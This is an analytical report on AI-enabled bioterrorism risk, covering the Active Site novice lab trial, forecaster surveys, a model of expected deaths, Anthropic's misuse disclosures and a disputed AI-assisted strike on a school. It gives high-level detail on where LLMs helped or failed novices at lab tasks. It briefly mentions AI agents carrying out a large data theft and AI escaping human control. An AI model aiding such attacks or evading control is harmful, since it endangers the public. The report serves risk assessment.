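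The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that an LLM made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true effect probably lies between a reduction of about a quarter and a 2.6-fold increase. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it carries less weight than the planned one. The estimate for completing all three core tasks was 1.32, which gives no evidence that small gains at each stage multiply over a long project, though in principle they could.

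LLM users also got further before they failed. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the LLM group reached the step. These results are not independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. Allowing for this, Hong and colleagues put the probability that LLMs helped people progress at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. LLMs seem to have been good at getting people started, which matters for an attacker who has longer than the study's eight weeks.

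Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single LLM. Over the eight weeks, LLM users came to think less of the help they were getting, while people without LLMs grew more convinced that they were missing out. Watching someone perform a task may teach it better than reading about it, which fits the sceptics' account of skill. But a free online video is much easier to access than an apprenticeship in a weapons laboratory, and if novices can learn from videos, the barrier is lower than Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel suppose.

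A later review of the trial's records suggests that bad advice caused some of the failures that had been attributed to poor laboratory skill. For *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint project of SecureBio and RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) read the LLM group's conversations and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis found that 56 of the 60 LLM users who requested materials had asked for the right ones, but many of them had asked for several items and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 used an approach that could have worked, and 12 of them succeeded. That puts the success rate at the bench at about 41%, compared with the 21% implied by the original count. The 29 may also have been more capable than the others, who might not have done as well even with correct advice. Still, choosing the approach was work done at a computer, and the models often got it wrong.

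This matters for what newer models might do, since better models can correct bad advice more easily than they can make up for a user's lack of laboratory practice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that held participants back, and that they cope better with badly worded questions. That finding comes from the models' on-screen answers, not from laboratory work, and in November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues still described laboratory trials with more advanced models as future work. One reason for the delay is the money and time such trials take. METR estimates that the Active Site trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, and AI companies released four leading models while it was running.

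AISI has reported a more positive result from its own unpublished studies, in which novices with an LLM succeeded at hard laboratory tasks, and those who consulted it more were more likely to succeed. It gave no figures and did not say how people without an LLM performed. In the Active Site trial, heavier use did not predict success at growing cells. Even if heavier users do succeed more often, that may be because keen and careful people ask more questions and also do better work.

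### What the trial left out

An attacker would face obstacles that the participants did not. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, and simplified some of the work. Participants never had to combine the separate tasks into one project. The virus they made is also easier to produce than influenza. Portside's *What AI Can and Cannot Do in Biosecurity* (2026), a reposted newsletter by the epidemiologist Katelyn Jetelina, lists as an open question how much of the barrier is knowledge and how much is skill, equipment and time for repeated attempts.

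Other features of the trial probably made the participants less capable than a determined attacker. They had 156 hours, could not study at home and could not ask anyone for help, even on a public forum. They received four hours of training in using LLMs, and 40% of the LLM group never uploaded a photograph for the model to examine. They worked for hourly pay and a bonus. A motivated person with a year to work and a 2026 model would have advantages that none of the participants had, but nobody knows whether these would outweigh the lack of a ready-made laboratory.

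### What forecasters expected

Before the results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the median predictions in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*: 12% of the internet group and 27% of the LLM group would complete the core tasks. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest with 8% and 16%. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts fell in between.

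The virologists were wrong mostly about novices and only partly about AI. They expected LLMs to raise the success rate by a third, whereas superforecasters expected it to double. But the virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed at all. People who have long had a skill may forget how hard it was to learn, which is a sign that some of it is tacit. The survey included only 17 virologists, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, the result is a reason to be wary of expert opinion on how easily amateurs could do laboratory work, with or without a chatbot.

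After learning the results, the forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the risk of a large man-made outbreak. They also predicted that 7% of LLM users would complete the core tasks in a repeat of the trial in 2026, and 11% in one in 2030. The forecasters had just learned that they had overestimated AI, and Rodriguez and colleagues' findings about newer models give some reason to think they may have overcorrected by predicting such slow improvement.

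### Whether novices are the right people to study

Some critics of the trial accept its findings but think it tested the wrong people. Someone with laboratory training may lack only one piece of a project, so AI could make that person dangerous well before it does the same for a beginner. If regulators wait for novices to succeed in trials, they will recognize the danger late. The known cases of concern are consistent with this argument. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, describes the users in all five cases Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 as scientists.

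The case for studying novices rests on their numbers. Suppose that one person in a million wants to cause mass death, in a country with 300 million untrained people and 300,000 trained biologists. On average, 300 untrained people and 0.3 trained biologists would have the motive. The trained group would be the greater danger only if each member were more than a thousand times as likely to succeed as an untrained person. That is possible when a novice's chance is close to zero, but becomes less plausible as AI improves. The example also assumes that training is unrelated to motive or opportunity, and the anthrax letters of 2001 give some reason to doubt this. The FBI concluded that they came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, who already had the skill, the equipment and the material.

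The published laboratory trials cannot show which of these views is right, because they tested only novices. Hong and colleagues found no sign that participants with more biology experience gained more from LLMs, but no participant had much experience. METR's Righetti wants trials with experts to begin soon and expects them to be harder to run. Experts are difficult to recruit, success at new research is harder to define than success at a known procedure, and the work needs closer oversight. Experts also differ so much in ability that two small groups would rarely be comparable. Researchers could avoid this problem by comparing each expert's results on two similar tasks, one done with AI and one without.

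## How likely an attack is, and whether another AI disaster would come first

No deliberate attack has ever caused an epidemic, so researchers have asked forecasters to estimate the risk because they can't calculate it from past cases. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey, published in 2025, of 46 biology and biosecurity experts and 22 superforecasters. The median expert put the chance that people would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 in 2028 at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

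Most participants thought AI would not do that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had done it by April 2025. The Institute thought models had probably also reached another of the capabilities, giving strong answers to long written questions about biological threats.

The risk may still be below 1.5% a year. In the survey that accompanied the Active Site trial, Parry and colleagues asked about a similar event, a 2028 outbreak causing 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median forecast was still 0.3%, even though o3's result was known by the time of the survey. The two surveys questioned different groups, but the comparison suggests that forecasters respond less to a real test score than to an imagined one. Safeguards may also explain some of the gap. In the 2025 survey, experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make a dangerous virus. They lowered it to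 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

The chance of an AI-enabled attack must be lower than any of these figures. They include attacks carried out without AI, and Parry and colleagues explain in a footnote that "human-caused" also covers accidents, such as a laboratory leak. The forecasters also disagreed widely. A quarter of them put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter put it at 1% or more.

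After learning that LLMs had not helped novices finish the Active Site tasks, 65 forecasters answered again: 26 lowered their forecasts, 30 kept them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The forecasters also considered a future trial in which 25% of novices succeeded with LLMs and 5% without. Their median forecast rose to only 0.7% under that fivefold uplift, so they evidently thought that obstacles other than the skills the trial tested do much to prevent epidemics.

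### From laboratory skill to expected deaths

Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, tried to calculate how a gain in skill would change the risk. His model, published by the research organisation GovAI, covers only lone attackers, meaning up to five people who take no orders from a state or terrorist organisation. It includes epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people, a tenth of the threshold in the 2025 survey.

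Righetti's model assumes an AI that would raise the share of science and engineering graduates who can make a known virus within three months from 1% to 11%. It would also help graduates write attack plans that judges score at 7 out of 9, compared with about 3.5 for teams with only the internet in RAND's red-team study. The Active Site trial found nothing close to the assumed gain in making a virus, so Righetti's model describes a possible future.

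The table gives his main inputs before and after that change. The last row is a calculation from the others.

| | Biologists with doctorates | Science graduates | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could afford to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share able to make the virus | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would get past practical obstacles | 67% | 26% | 26% |
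| Attempts a year per million capable people | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Attacks per century | 0.6 → 1.2 | 0.2 → 3.4 | 0.05 → 1.0 |

Before the change, 1% of the 20 million science graduates can make the virus, and 26% of those would get past obstacles such as DNA screening and the police, which leaves about 52,000 capable people. After the change, there are about 570,000. If 0.06 per million of those 570,000 try in a given year, the world can expect an attack from this group roughly every 29 years.

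Across all three groups, the expected number of attacks rises from about 0.8 to 5.7 per century. Righetti assumes that one attack in five starts an epidemic, which gives a yearly epidemic risk of about 0.16% before the change and 1.1% after it. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, come from simulations that let every input vary.

He then assumes, based on the record of natural epidemics, that an epidemic kills 2.5 million people on average once started. He estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without the AI and 14,000 with it, an increase of 12,000. Multiplying his inputs together gives about 26,000 deaths a year with the AI, because his published totals are medians of the simulated results and a few enormous epidemics pull the average well above the median.

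The model is also relevant to the dispute over whether novices or experts are the greater danger. Before the change, biologists with doctorates account for about three-quarters of the expected attacks, although they are a tiny share of the population. Afterwards, people without such doctorates account for about four-fifths. The number of capable people grows elevenfold but the risk only sevenfold, because Righetti thinks the newly capable are much less likely than biologists to attempt an attack.

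The weakest part of the estimate is the number of people who would try. Righetti bases it partly on about two attackers in the past 30 years who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, and partly on comparisons with crimes such as attempts to assassinate US presidents. He also assumes that better odds of success would double the share of non-biologists who try. Without that assumption, the yearly risk would rise to about 0.7%, not 1.1%. He estimates that only about 8% of people who put a month into such a project would keep going for a year, so AI would have to speed novices up a great deal, not just help the most persistent.

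His 90% range for the risk with AI runs from 0.15% to about 13% a year. Eleven outside reviewers, six of them subject experts and five superforecasters, gave somewhat lower medians, with the yearly risk rising from 0.1% to 0.6% and expected deaths from 2,000 to 8,000. All these estimates leave out the effect of any new safeguards and the risk from states and larger terrorist groups.

### What forecasters expect to happen first

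Even if the risk of a biological attack were 1% a year, another kind of AI disaster could still be more likely to come first. The most direct evidence on how these risks compare comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which reports a survey from May and June 2026 in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) series.

The median expert gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. Experts and superforecasters both saw an even chance that such an event, if it happens, would come by 2035, which implies roughly a one in three chance of an event by then. By comparison, a steady 0.2% annual chance of a man-made epidemic with 100,000 deaths, including accidental ones, adds up to about 5% by 2050.

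Forecasters most often expected the event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks, and next most often from military systems that use AI. Deliberate weaponisation of AI by people, which is not limited to biological weapons, ranked lower, along with transport accidents.

This is good evidence against the claim that biology will come first at a low threshold. But financial damage was enough for an event to count, so a question about deaths alone might have produced a different order. The Institute's summary also ranks the causes by how often forecasters named them, without giving a probability for each.

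A survey of American national security specialists offers only weak evidence that a biological disaster would come first. In *AI and the Future of National Security*, Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues (2026) report that 25 of their 111 respondents answered an optional section on chemical and biological weapons. Of those 25, 70% (about 17 people) thought AI was already raising the risk of bioweapons development (33%) or would do so within two to three years (37%). The researchers recruited through professional networks, which probably attracted people already worried about AI.

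Respondents were also judging whether the risk would rise, not whether it would overtake other risks. In the biological section, 52% thought AI favoured attackers over defenders. In the cybersecurity section, which 42 people answered, 57% thought the same about their own field, and 92% said that AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own. These results don't show which field will suffer a catastrophe first. Those who answered the biological questions also disagreed about how much AI's ability to design pathogens matters while growing and spreading them remains hard.

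MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* used a larger panel of 272 experts, but it doesn't show which kind of AI disaster would come first either. It used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see the group's answers in between. The panel judged that 18 of 24 types of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if companies and governments carried on as they were. Biological weapons share a category with hacking, "Cyberattacks, weapon development, and mass harm". The panel rated AI with dangerous capabilities most likely to be catastrophic, at 21.5%, and that category also covers both weapons and cyber offence, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026). The study also counted purely financial losses and harms such as the collapse of democratic norms as catastrophes,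 so the percentages are not forecasts of mass death.

### Misuse on record

Forecasts can be checked against what people have already done with AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) is useful for this because the same company looked for both kinds of misuse among users of its models. The report covers activity that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

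The cyber operations had real victims. A group whose methods and targets fit Russian state espionage went after more than 20 organisations, many of them in the Ukrainian government, and stole over 300,000 national identity records from a government agency in North Africa. Criminals stole more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from a technology company and threatened to publish it. AI agents did nearly all the work in one theft, which reached the accounts of more than 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

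The five biological cases are much more ambiguous. Besides the two about enhancing viruses, one was a grant application to study how certain viruses evade the immune system, and two involved designing toxins computationally, which the researchers described largely as medical work. Anthropic does not claim that any of these scientists intended harm, and it judged that the model's help in one of the virus cases was mainly clerical. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to state institutions that it considers adversarial and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

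On this record, AI-enabled cyberattacks are an established harm, while AI-enabled biological attacks remain a possibility. This is partly because cyberattacks are easier for companies to detect. Extortionists contact their victims within days or weeks, but a weapons programme would stay secret for years, and its scientists would ask many of the same questions as vaccine researchers. Anthropic points out that thousands of scientists in the Soviet programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research. The lack of a proven biological case is therefore weaker evidence of safety than it appears. The cyber cases are evidence of theft, spying and extortion, harms that fall far short of 50 deaths.

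### The strike on the school in Minab

An AI disaster that meets the 50-death threshold may already have happened. The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026, and a strike on a school in the Iranian city of Minab killed about 120 children. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, from November 2026, reports that Maven, an AI-enabled military system made by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

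AI's role in the deaths is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Amodei did not know what role, if any, Claude had played in the strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision.

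The death toll is more than twice the threshold, so whether it counts as an AI catastrophe depends on what would have happened without AI. If officers working from the same outdated intelligence would have chosen the same building, AI was involved but did not cause the disaster. If the system's speed, or its users' trust in it, led people to skip a check they would otherwise have made, then the first AI catastrophe of this size was military, and a biological attack can no longer be the first. There is not yet enough public evidence to tell which is true.

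### When the threshold is 100,000 deaths

People who fear bioweapons most can best argue that 50 deaths is too low a bar, and that only disasters that kill at least 100,000 people are worth ranking. Righetti chose to study epidemics partly because they are more likely than most other threats to kill that many. To match an epidemic that keeps spreading, a cyberattack would have to shut down electricity, water or hospitals across a large area for a long time, despite engineers' efforts to restore them. None of Anthropic's cyber cases comes close to disruption on that scale.

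AI might make epidemics deadlier as well as more frequent. In Righetti's most severe scenario, AI also helps attackers identify more dangerous viruses. This raises the yearly risk only slightly, from 1.05% to 1.3%, but it raises expected deaths from 14,000 a year to about 52,000.

The argument works well against other misuses by individuals and small groups but is less convincing against disasters that nobody intends. Of the 42 people who answered the nuclear section of the national security survey, 62% put mistaken or ambiguous AI-assisted warnings among the top three AI risks to nuclear weapons systems, and respondents feared accidental use most. An AI system that escaped human control could also kill on this scale. Experts in the LEAP survey put the chance that, by 2050, an AI-related catastrophe would kill more than a tenth of humanity within five years at 5% if AI advances rapidly and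 1% if it advances slowly. The published summary does not break those figures down by cause.

In a forecasting tournament held from June to October 2022, both experts and superforecasters rated biological risks as less likely than nuclear weapons or AI to cause a catastrophe or human extinction, according to *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*. The tournament ended before ChatGPT was released, and it treated AI and biology as separate dangers. None of the later surveys asked forecasters whether an AI-enabled epidemic, a nuclear war that AI helped to start or a loss of control over AI would be the first to kill 100,000 people.
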